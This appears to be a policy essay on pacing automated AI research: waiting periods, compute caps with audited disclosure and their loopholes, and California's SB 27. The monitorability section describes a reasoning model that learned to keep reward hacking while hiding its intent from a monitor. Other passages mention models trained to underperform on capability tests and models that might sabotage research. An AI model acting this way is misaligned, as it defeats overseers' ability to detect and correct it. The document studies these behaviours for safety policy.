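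In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute 1.37. Someone who overlooked the extra compute would have to assume that labour had grown 3.5-fold to explain the same progress. The two causes are hard to separate, since a company might not have bought the compute if AI had not made it worth having. But a waiting period takes away only the newest model and leaves the compute in place, so the lower estimate is a better guide to what the rule would achieve. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours limits on research compute.

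Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that AI research can lead to runaway progress with feedback close to today's strength. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback would have to be about five to ten times stronger for progress to sustain itself.

To see what that means, call the strength of the loop *r*. An improvement of one unit in AI leads, through faster research, to a further improvement of *r* units, which leads to another of *r*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is:

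total improvement = 1 / (1 − *r*)

Naam's estimate puts the strength of the present loop between 0.1 and 0.2, on a scale where a loop that just sustains itself has a strength of 1. Each unit of progress from people and new chips would then grow to between 1.11 and 1.25 units, which is a useful gain but far from an explosion. At a strength of 0.9, it would grow to ten units, and at 1 or above the total would have no limit.

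Naam gives several reasons to think the loop is weak. Real research is harder than benchmark tasks, and large improvements in what AI can do bring much smaller improvements in research. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so a company needs exponentially more resources to keep the same pace. Better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing.

He also wrote in his September essay that there was no sign of acceleration, but METR's November assessment of Anthropic undercuts that claim. Google DeepMind has since credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin notes, although this is the company's own account. The rest of his argument could still hold if progress is accelerating. A loop too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress, and growing compute can speed it up further. A doubling of the pace over a year could come from either a runaway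 loop or a weak one, and distinguishing them would require knowing whether the acceleration persists when compute and staff stop growing.

Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data is needed. A 14-day waiting period is a safeguard in case he is wrong, and if he is right, it will delay little but also have little downside. However, it addresses only one danger. Naam still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and a waiting period would not slow the part that comes from more chips and larger training runs.

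### Choosing algorithms that people can check

A developer can also slow down by being selective about new methods. Anthropic's assessment of algorithmic changes could lead it to reject or postpone a method that would have made its next model more capable. Unlike a waiting period, such a decision affects software efficiency.

A company can make capability growth more gradual by introducing changes one at a time. Suppose five methods each raise software efficiency by half. A model that used all five would have about 7.6 times the effective compute of its predecessor without any more chips. If the company adds one method per model, each step is only 1.5-fold, and its staff can tell which change was responsible if a model starts to behave badly. Testing the changes in small experiments takes less compute. Five changes need only six runs, one without any of them and one for each, while testing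 every combination would take 32. However, testing changes singly can miss problems that appear only when two methods are used together, and small experiments can miss those that appear only at full scale.

Another choice is to keep a model's reasoning readable. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, examines what developers give up by doing so. The researchers trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and had a second model monitor it. The monitor caught cheating far more reliably when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and output. The researchers then penalised the model in training whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but too much led it to keep cheating without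 writing down its intentions.

They concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by forgoing the initial gains that training the reasoning directly can bring. A later OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), found a second form of the tax. A smaller model that reasons at greater length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more compute to run. If each research task takes 50% more compute, a company with a fixed number of chips can complete a third fewer tasks. Readable reasoning therefore slows the loop a little, by making AI labour more expensive, and makes the loop easier to supervise.

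A company could also keep an architecture that it understands well when a more efficient one becomes available. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a design that needs twice as much compute for the same result puts the company about 3.6 months behind, and one that needs ten times as much puts it a year behind. After this one-time delay, its capability grows as fast as before, unless the safer design is also harder to improve.

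Forgoing an efficient design also creates an overhang, which is more awkward than one from unused hardware. A company that abandoned the safer design could in principle make a tenfold step in its next training run, using the chips it already had. A rival that learned of the more efficient method could do the same. Choosing the safer design therefore protects best when all the leading developers do it, or when the design has commercial advantages. For example, customers who have to explain a model's decisions to a regulator might prefer one whose reasoning they can read.

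### Whether the offer is too small

Häggström finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He had compared Anthropic to a driver in fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50, but after seeing the figures he thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits come to 84 days, less than three months.

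His calculation is deliberately favourable to Anthropic. He assumes that all progress stops during each wait, and he says six generations may be a gross overestimate. If each model doubled the speed of research and staff kept working with the previous one, the six waits would gain 42 days. The AI Futures Project's estimates of two and four weeks are even lower.

Häggström's main objection is moral. Amodei would like a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, but will not adopt a waiting period alone. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander has argued against this position, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have defended it.

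Amodei is staying in the race partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The modelled delays somewhat support his caution about acting alone. A 90-day wait would postpone the second milestone by about five months, which is more than the usual gap between American companies, and a 14-day wait would postpone it by about four weeks. This reasoning holds only if the world is safer with Anthropic near the front, which Häggström disputes.

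Amodei also believes that a leading company can change how others behave, in what he calls a Race to the Top. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He accepts that leading also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own experience of recruitment, which is a weak basis for expecting rivals to give up weeks of research. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Neither proposal is a waiting period, so that practice has yet to spread.

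The announcement did not visibly hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose almost 16% that day, though Radar Digital attributes part of the rise to a recovery in technology stocks and Anthropic's inclusion in share indexes. A company that can delay a training run without losing investors has more room to slow down than one would expect from competitive pressure alone. Nobody can infer from one day of trading how investors would react to a six-month delay.

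Lifland's judgement falls between Häggström's and Amodei's. He thinks far more delay is necessary, but calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and values them as practice. That seems right, provided Anthropic treats the period as a real trial. Two weeks is barely enough time for one thorough round of tests for dangerous abilities, so any single wait will add only modest safety. But the company can learn which tasks its staff count as capability research, how often they ask for exceptions and how much slower they work without the newest model. Anthropic intends to publish updates on its voluntary measures, and including these findings would help anyone drafting a longer waiting period.

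## A cap on the share of computing power spent on capability research

Under an R&D compute cap, a company may use at most a set share of its computing power to improve capability, and can use the rest for customers, safety research and monitoring. Larsen and Dean, of the AI Futures Project, proposed the cap in November 2026. A waiting period, by contrast, keeps a company's newest model away from its capability researchers but leaves them all their computing power.

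The proposal has two parts. Companies first publish an audited breakdown of how they use their compute, which Larsen and Dean call a Verified Compute Allocation Disclosure. They then move compute away from capability research, as in this example:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
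| Serving customers, all other work | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capability, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Under the cap, capability work, including customer work that feeds back into training, falls from 66% to 20% of the company's compute. This leaves 2.7 times as much compute for other customer work. If demand is high enough, the company can earn more from its existing models while it develops new ones more slowly. Leicht thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. He notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might shift compute from research to serving users.

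### What companies would record and publish

The disclosure takes four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit, estimates how much compute was idle, and sorts the jobs into capability work and everything else. AI does some of the sorting and people do the rest.
3. It publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimated error rate.
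4. An independent auditor checks the result.

The log for a research job also records its code and data, the agent that started it, and any jobs or agents the job started. If an agent working on a safety project launches a training run, an auditor can trace the run back to that project. The breakdown also has to include idle compute. In the example, idle compute is 7% of the total, almost half of what a 15% cap would allow for capability research, so a company that could label busy chips as idle would have a large loophole.

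Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capability work, weighted by compute so that larger projects are more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute used by these projects were going to capability research, the chance that the sample included none of that research would be about 4% (0.9³⁰). If only 2% were, the chance would be 55% for a single report but only 9% for four reports in a row. Sampling helps only if readers can recognise capability research from the company's descriptions.

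Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the figures in documents where a false statement has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and moving to financial disclosures or dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully to avoid signing something untrue.

Audited figures on compute use would be useful even without a cap. Larsen and Dean argue that any real slowdown must either reduce an input or make a company use its inputs less efficiently, for example by avoiding a design whose reasoning people can't read. A company could evade almost any such rule by hiding some of its chips and ignoring the rule on those. If a company's compute were fully accounted for, rivals could believe it when it said it was slowing down, and might be more willing to slow down too.

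### Telling safety work from capability work

Much AI research makes models both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. They admit they have no crisp definition, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from work that falls outside it.

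This strict rule makes cheating harder but could discourage useful safety research. A project that makes models both safer and slightly more capable has to compete for the capped 15% with projects that only increase capability.

In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a minimum share of compute for published safety research, to avoid having to police the boundary between safety and capability research. Companies would publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. However, companies might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the research less relevant. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if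 all of it went to capability research, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the arrangement worked.

Safety research would still advance capability somewhat. When the group modelled a 25% minimum for safety research, it assumed that this work would advance capability as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capability research. A company that nominally spent 5% of its compute on capability research would then effectively be spending 10%.

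### Different chips and customer data

A large developer may use several generations of Nvidia chips alongside Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Larsen and Dean would convert them all into one unit, such as Nvidia H100 equivalents. But the right conversion depends on the task, because a newer chip might be twice as fast as an older one at serving customers but four times as fast at training.

Suppose a company has 1,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones, and uses 200 of the new ones for capability research. If each new chip counts as two old ones, research takes 400 of 3,000 units, or 13%. If each counts as four, it takes 800 of 5,000, or 16%. The choice of ratio therefore determines whether the company complies with a 15% cap, even though it uses its chips in the same way. Larsen and Dean would have companies publish their ratios, so that outsiders can at least see the choice. A regulator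 could go further and set the same ratios for every company.

A company could also get around the cap by training its next model on conversations with customers, on paraphrases of them, or on data it pays an outside firm to generate with its models. The chips that produced this data would appear to be serving a customer while they helped to build the next model. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would have forbidden companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from outside. The November version lets them train on customer data but counts the compute used to produce it as capability work.

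Some customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of what they send. The log for these jobs would show the account, the model and the amount of text, but no transcript. This protects the customers' privacy but makes their accounts an obvious place to hide research.

### An audit error of about 6%

Larsen and Dean think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a real slowdown, since a cap that slows companies' progress gives them a strong motive to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% despite that motive.

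Executives might lie, or staff might conspire without their knowledge. Companies might also drift into favourable classifications without any explicit deception. The main concerns behind the proposal are that a company could use computing power outside the company or label capability research as something else. The proposal would have each report state explicitly that the company does neither.

The effect of a 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the reported figure, a company that reports 15% is using at most about 16%. If it is six percentage points of all the company's compute, the true figure could be 21%, which is 40% over the cap. The 6% is also a forecast for a proposed system, not something auditors have measured. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly because of the urgency and are not very confident in any given detail.

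### How much a cut in compute slows progress

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI models that do AI research. The AI Futures Project makes many of its estimates with a mathematical model called the AI Futures Model. An adapted version simulates what happens when a company's research compute suddenly falls.

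The adapted model represents a company's capability by the effective compute *E* of its best AI model. Training adds to it each year:

yearly increase in *E* = *T* × *S*

Here *T* is training compute per year and *S* is software efficiency at the time, since a new algorithm can't improve training runs that have already ended. A simpler approach would multiply all the training a company has ever done by today's efficiency. A tenfold cut would then seem to slow progress by only about half or less, because better software would keep raising the value assigned to old training.

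Software improves faster with more research effort *R*, and more slowly as researchers use up the easier ideas:

growth rate of *S* = *R* / *S*^β

The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

Suppose compute falls by a factor *k* and research effort by a smaller factor *r*. Capability growth first drops by a factor of *k*, because the company is doing that much less training. But the company still has its best model and its software keeps improving, so each unit of training gradually adds more capability. Growth partly recovers until capability and software are improving at the same rate. From then on, progress is slower by a factor *N* than it would have been at the same level of capability without the cuts.

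To find *N*, consider what the company needs in order to reach that level. With *k* times less training compute and *N* times slower progress, its software must be *k*/*N* times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Those extra improvements use up more of the easy ideas, which slows software research by a further factor of (*k*/*N*)^β. The total slowdown is therefore:

*N* = *r* × (*k*/*N*)^β

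Solving for *N* gives:

*N* = *r*^(1/(1+β)) × *k*^(β/(1+β))

For example, if a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort fourfold and β = 0.5, then *N* = 4^(2/3) × 10^(1/3), or about 5.4. The company needs software 1.8 times as efficient to reach the same capability, and finding those efficiency gains raises the slowdown from 4 to 5.4. The slowdown would be fourfold if ideas did not get harder to find, and would approach tenfold if they got harder to find extremely quickly.

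In simulations using the AI Futures Project's range of assumptions, a tenfold cut in compute for capability research slows progress by a median of about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before AI fully automates programming, the median is about fivefold. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The result also depends on how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers.

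The sixfold figure comes from comparing two companies whose compute stops growing at the same moment, one of them after a tenfold cut, so it doesn't show the slowdown relative to today's growth. The model also treats AI development as one continuous training run. Real companies sometimes train a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with less compute, so a real cut might slow them more than the model predicts. But the model also assumes that a company cuts experiments, automated researchers and final training runs by the same proportion. A real company would drop its least useful work first and lose less.

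### From a tenfold cut to a 15% cap

Moving from 64% to 15% is a cut of about 4.3-fold. If research effort responds to compute in the same way over the whole range, the slowdown is a fixed power of the cut, and the results for a tenfold cut can be scaled down:

| Share left for capability research | Cut in compute | Median slowdown | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.5 to 1.9 |
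| 19% | 3.4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.9 to 3.0 |
| 15% | 4.3-fold | 3.1-fold | 2.2 to 3.7 |
| 6.4% | 10-fold | 6-fold | 3.5 to 8 |

If an intelligence explosion were six months away at full speed, a 3.1-fold slowdown would put it about 19 months away, a delay of just over a year, which fits Larsen and Dean's estimate. If it were two years away, the same calculation would give a delay of about four years, but that is far too high because a cap on the share lets research compute grow as the company buys more chips. The table also shows that a large audit error, with a true share of 21%, would reduce the slowdown to about 2.4-fold.

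### A model in which progress follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends. From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizons and the compute used for AI research and development both grew at steady exponential rates. The paper assumes that time horizons depend on effective compute, and that algorithms improve only through experiment compute. It follows that:

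growth rate of time horizons = *c* × growth rate of compute

where *c* is constant. If compute has been growing fourfold a year and slows to twofold, its growth rate has halved (two doublings a year have become one). Time horizons would then also double half as often.

The researchers tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose developers varied the compute while keeping the algorithms nearly the same. Time horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, and the slope was similar in both families. The line flattened somewhat at the top. The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

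Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Halving compute growth would halve the growth of time horizons, or reduce it by about 45% if human researchers make a separate contribution.

A cap on the share of compute spent on capability research lowers the amount once and then lets it rise again, unlike a slowdown in compute growth. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, such a cut eventually delays progress by as long as compute growth takes to make it up. A company whose compute grows fivefold a year makes up a 4.3-fold cut in about 11 months. At threefold growth, it takes about 16 months. These delays are again close to a year, although the model includes no feedback from AI research.

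The two calculations are less independent than they look, since both treat compute as the main bottleneck. Whitfill and colleagues leave out AI labour and say that their model holds only until better software alone can drive runaway progress. The AI Futures Model includes AI labour but gives experiment compute almost all the weight during the fastest period. If automated researchers could get the same results from far fewer experiments, for instance by predicting which ones would fail, a cap would gain less time than either model predicts.

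Events in 2026 also test the proportional rule. Whitfill and colleagues took the trend to be a doubling of time horizons every seven months. Time horizons now double about twice as fast, so under the rule research compute should be growing about twice as fast too. METR was confident that training compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, while Tadepalli attributed much of it to extra compute for research. If Tadepalli is right, the rule may still roughly hold. Otherwise AI labour already matters more than the model allows.

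### Caps and waiting periods compared

A cap lengthens the work on every new model by roughly the same factor, while a waiting period adds at most a fixed number of days. Which one slows development more therefore depends on how long each generation of models takes.

Suppose a cap makes research three times slower, and compare it with a 60-day waiting period. As each generation arrives faster, the newest model also speeds up research more:

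| Time to the next model at full speed | Speedup from the newest model | With the cap | With the wait | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.2-fold | 540 days | 190 days | 550 days |
| 60 days | 2-fold | 180 days | 90 days | 210 days |
| 10 days | 10-fold | 30 days | 64 days | 84 days |

Almost all the slowing comes from the cap when models take half a year to develop, but the wait contributes more when they take ten days. With a cap alone, a company could still produce a new generation every month, leaving people very little time to study each one.

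The AI Futures Project found the same pattern when it modelled a nine-month waiting period against minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety. Progress was faster under the waiting period while models were weak, and slower once they were strong. Shorter waits delay progress less overall than the cap does. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the AI Futures Project's latest model, that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay from the 15% cap is roughly a year. These figures use slightly different milestones, but the difference is large.

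Waiting periods also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. They can lead a company to release models to the public before using them in its own research, which gives society more warning.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather block the internal use of new models than reallocate compute, mainly as part of a system based on risk assessments. elifland and romeo published their comparison partly in response. They think the two methods are similar enough that if one is much easier to get adopted, people should push for that one.

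A regulator could also make up for the cap's weakness at high capability by lowering the permitted share as models improve. The AI Futures Project suggests basing the share on a combined index of capability tests, some of them private. Companies might train their models to do badly on those tests, but the group thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on AI research tasks and searching the companies' research for attempts to hide abilities.

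### Ways around a cap

Leicht mainly objects that companies can game limits on inputs fairly easily. Some ways of doing so don't break the rules. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that some uses of compute raise capability much more than others. Reasoning training often brings larger gains per unit of compute than other work done after pretraining. A company under a cap could concentrate on the most productive methods, so its progress would slow less than its compute figures suggest.

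Good ideas may also take little compute to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would do much to slow this kind of innovation. Under a 15% cap, a developer with the equivalent of a million H100s would still have 150,000 for capability research, enough for many small experiments. However, Barnett found that among innovations that took significant resources, compute requirements doubled every year. If that continues, a cap will affect more of the important work over time.

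*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* objects to relying on totals, because a figure such as the split between training and serving customers reveals little about whether a company is secretly developing a forbidden model. Inspectors therefore need evidence about individual jobs that nobody can forge. The argument assumes the hardest case, in which two hostile states with excellent hackers check on each other. Larsen and Dean partly answer the objection by having auditors work from a log of individual jobs as well as the published totals. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors embedded in the companies and backed by government enforcement should be enough for rules within one country, but agrees that an international agreement would need stronger checks built into the hardware.

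### Whose compute should pay for safety

In Larsen and Dean's example, customers and safety research both gain at the expense of capability research. An economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives reason to doubt that safety research has to get its compute from capability research. The model imagines a regulator who wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe but limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability may be delayed.

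Moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51% in one scenario, and from 25% to 14% in another. In both, the best tested rule that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Cutting capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models.

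This seriously challenges the idea that safety requires a cap, though Gan's limit on delays rules out the longest slowdowns from the start. The result also depends on whether compute spent on safety research lowers risk as the model assumes. If that research is limited by how fast people think or institutions respond, extra compute can't replace extra time.

IFP, a think tank, would make the restriction conditional. A government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. A company would face incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as into serving customers and developing new applications, only if it exceeded a threshold. This avoids slowing useful progress before there is a clear danger. But a cap can take effect immediately only if logging and auditing already work, so companies would need to start disclosure early even under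 a conditional rule.

### Foreign rivals and what follows the cap

A cap on American companies does not bind Chinese ones. Parrack replies that the American advantage in compute becomes more valuable as AI improves, because each chip can then run more automated researchers and workers. He cites a ninefold advantage, which would leave American developers with more compute for capability research even under a strict cap. If they spent 15% of their compute on it and Chinese developers spent 64%, the Americans would still have about twice as much compute for that research (9 × 15 ÷ 64). If Chinese developers spent all of theirs, the Americans would still have about a third more. These totals ignore how each country divides its chips among companies, and Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its compute while the United States could not.

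A cap also leaves an overhang, because a company can move the chips that serve customers back to research. On the day the cap ended, a company could raise capability research from 15% of its computing power back to 64%, a 4.3-fold increase, without buying any chips.

Larsen and Dean think a year most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to adopt a more durable policy, preferably an international one, so that other limits replace the cap.

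## California's SB 27 and the attempt to set a pace by law

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would impose a compute cap and a waiting period on the largest AI developers. Until then, companies that slowed down had mostly done so by choice, and a company can drop a voluntary limit as soon as a rival pulls ahead. Five months before the bill was introduced, many of the people whose work it would slow had asked for government help with pacing.

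### What the companies' employees asked for

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they propose no speed or date. They want the tools to exist before anyone needs them, because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

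The request was limited enough for people with quite different views to sign it, including Amodei, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing works only if it happens internationally, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

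The signatories say they don't slow down on their own because competition puts every company and country under intense pressure to keep going. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same point when Becker presented his bill. According to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Adler said companies largely neglect even basic safety practices because they won't risk falling behind.

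Antitrust law makes it harder for rivals to solve this problem together. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to limit output. If three AI companies agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers could argue that the deal had deprived them of better products. Each company may slow down on its own, and rivals have more freedom to work on shared safety standards, but agreeing to wait is legally risky. A statute largely avoids this difficulty because each company obeys the state instead of making a deal with its competitors.

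### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed at least five elements for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and allow embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits that keep AI from reaching full recursive self-improvement, and would regulate the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. A tester who only receives a finished model can measure what it does, but learns little about how the company uses it in research or divides its computing power. Pacing rules mostly concern those internal decisions, so someone has to be able to see them. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House has also moved in this direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,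 Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Two California bills address similar issues. SB 27 deals with the speed of AI development, while Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, mainly concerns assessment and oversight. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) explains that AB 1 would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. The state would assign independent evaluators to large developers, and its Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

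A third approach is a complete halt. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that the same day's proposals included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Amodei opposes pausing but has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### What SB 27 would require

The bill applies to a "very large frontier developer". Lifland and colleagues define this as a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and has spent over $1 billion in the past 12 months on frontier AI research and development, including computing power and staff pay. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would cover the five companies moving fastest, without naming them.

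The compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The waiting period begins when a developer last changes a frontier model's weights. Until it ends, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security work. The developer may not use the model internally to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes. For example, a company could sell a new model on its first day and have it search for security flaws, but could not have it design a better training method.

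Companies would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power and on their models' capabilities. The reports would include surveys of staff on topics such as how much AI speeds up their work.

| Provision | Start | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | 1 April 2027 | The permitted percentage |
| Waiting period | 1 April 2027 | Its length |
| State agency's power to add limits | July 2027 | Which limits it would choose |
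| Independent verification of reports | 1 October 2028 | What verification would cost |

The law's effect depends heavily on how the blanks are filled. In the model, a 15% cap alone would cause a delay of about a year, and a 60-day wait alone would cause a delay of about four months. A 60% cap would hardly affect a company that now uses 64% of its compute for capability research.

From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could restrict the rate of progress in other ways, or require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety. News reports differ on how much the agency would control. Newsweek says the agency could set the cap and waiting period, whereas Lifland and colleagues say the bill itself imposes them. Both could be partly right, since The San Francisco Focal reports that the agency would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

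The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) adds that the agency could intervene only after certain findings, such as that AI is advancing at a pace that could threaten security or developers' control of their systems. This condition would protect companies from arbitrary limits, but the agency would have to recognise a dangerous acceleration in time, which is hard even for METR with access to a company's internal data.

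The April date is ambitious because California laws normally take effect no earlier than 1 January of the following year. An urgency measure can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Ways around the limits

Lifland and colleagues strongly support SB 27 and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors, but they have also published a long list of its weaknesses. Their main design concern is that both limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could do its research with smaller models, which would be exempt from the waiting period no matter how new they were.

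A run of that size is now small. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of peak speed could finish one in about three days. A company could therefore train a new model just under the limit every few weeks, using its latest methods each time.

Whether such a model would be useful depends on how fast software improves. Suppose the waiting period is six months. If software efficiency grew *k*-fold in that time, a new model just under the limit would match a six-month-old model trained with *k* times as much compute. At the earlier estimate of 2.8-fold growth a year, *k* would be only about 1.7. Matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take a tenfold gain in those six months, so the smaller model would be much less capable.

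Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably already improving fast enough for new small models to beat the older, larger models that could be used after a wait of several months. That implies much faster progress than the older estimate, which covered pretraining methods up to 2023. Distillation and reasoning training could explain some of the difference. Even if the loophole is narrow at first, it would widen as AI sped up research, which is when the waiting period is supposed to matter most. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

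The exemption could also weaken the cap if work on small models did not count towards it. Companies run most experiments well below full scale, so they could move much of their research outside the limit. The exemption also affects which companies the bill covers, because only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. If a company spent $3 billion a year on research but assigned $2.2 billion of it to smaller models, only $800 million would count, and the cap would not apply to it.

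Developers could also get around the limits by letting outside firms do the research. A startup that buys access to a new model could use it for AI research at once, and this would not count towards the developer's cap. If the startup found a training method that halved the compute needed, the developer could try to buy the method, hire the people who found it or acquire the firm. Lifland and colleagues worry mainly about results returning to developers in this way. A waiting period that also covered customers would prevent some of this but keep new models from the public for longer.

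### Late checks and uncertain penalties

Independent verification would begin 18 months after the cap. Until then, no outside check of a company's figures would be required, and the agency would have no power to audit them. This is a serious weakness because the rule gives companies a strong commercial reason to understate their research. Evaluators under AB 1 might do some of the checking earlier, but only if that bill also became law.

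The figures would be hard to compare anyway, because SB 27 measures computing power by counting operations and each developer would choose how to count them. A company with several types of chip could choose the counting method and assign its chips in whatever way made its research share look smallest. Companies with only one type would have less room to do this, so the rule could treat two equally careful developers differently.

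A violation could lead to a court order and a daily fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever was greater. Legislators have not yet set the percentage. A company at the bill's $1 billion threshold spends about $2.7 million a day on frontier research, and the leading developers spend far more, so they might treat $1 million a day as a cost of doing business. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a rate of 0.1% would raise the maximum to $50 million a day. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and it would carry no criminal penalties.

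Even a well-drafted law might come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives May 2027 as his median date for an AI that can fully automate AI research, and his colleagues' medians fall later that year. If they are right, companies would pass this milestone well before anyone independently checked their reports. These forecasts are unusually early. But 18 months without verification would be a mistake even in a slower takeoff, though there would be more time to correct it.

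### The case against SB 27

A limit can make development more dangerous if it pushes companies towards riskier methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises this concern about an OpenAI proposal to track progress by pretraining loss. If a law limited only pretraining loss, he says, companies would do more reinforcement learning instead, which may be a riskier route to the same capabilities. A company could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, agrees with these concerns but would still use loss as one of several measures.

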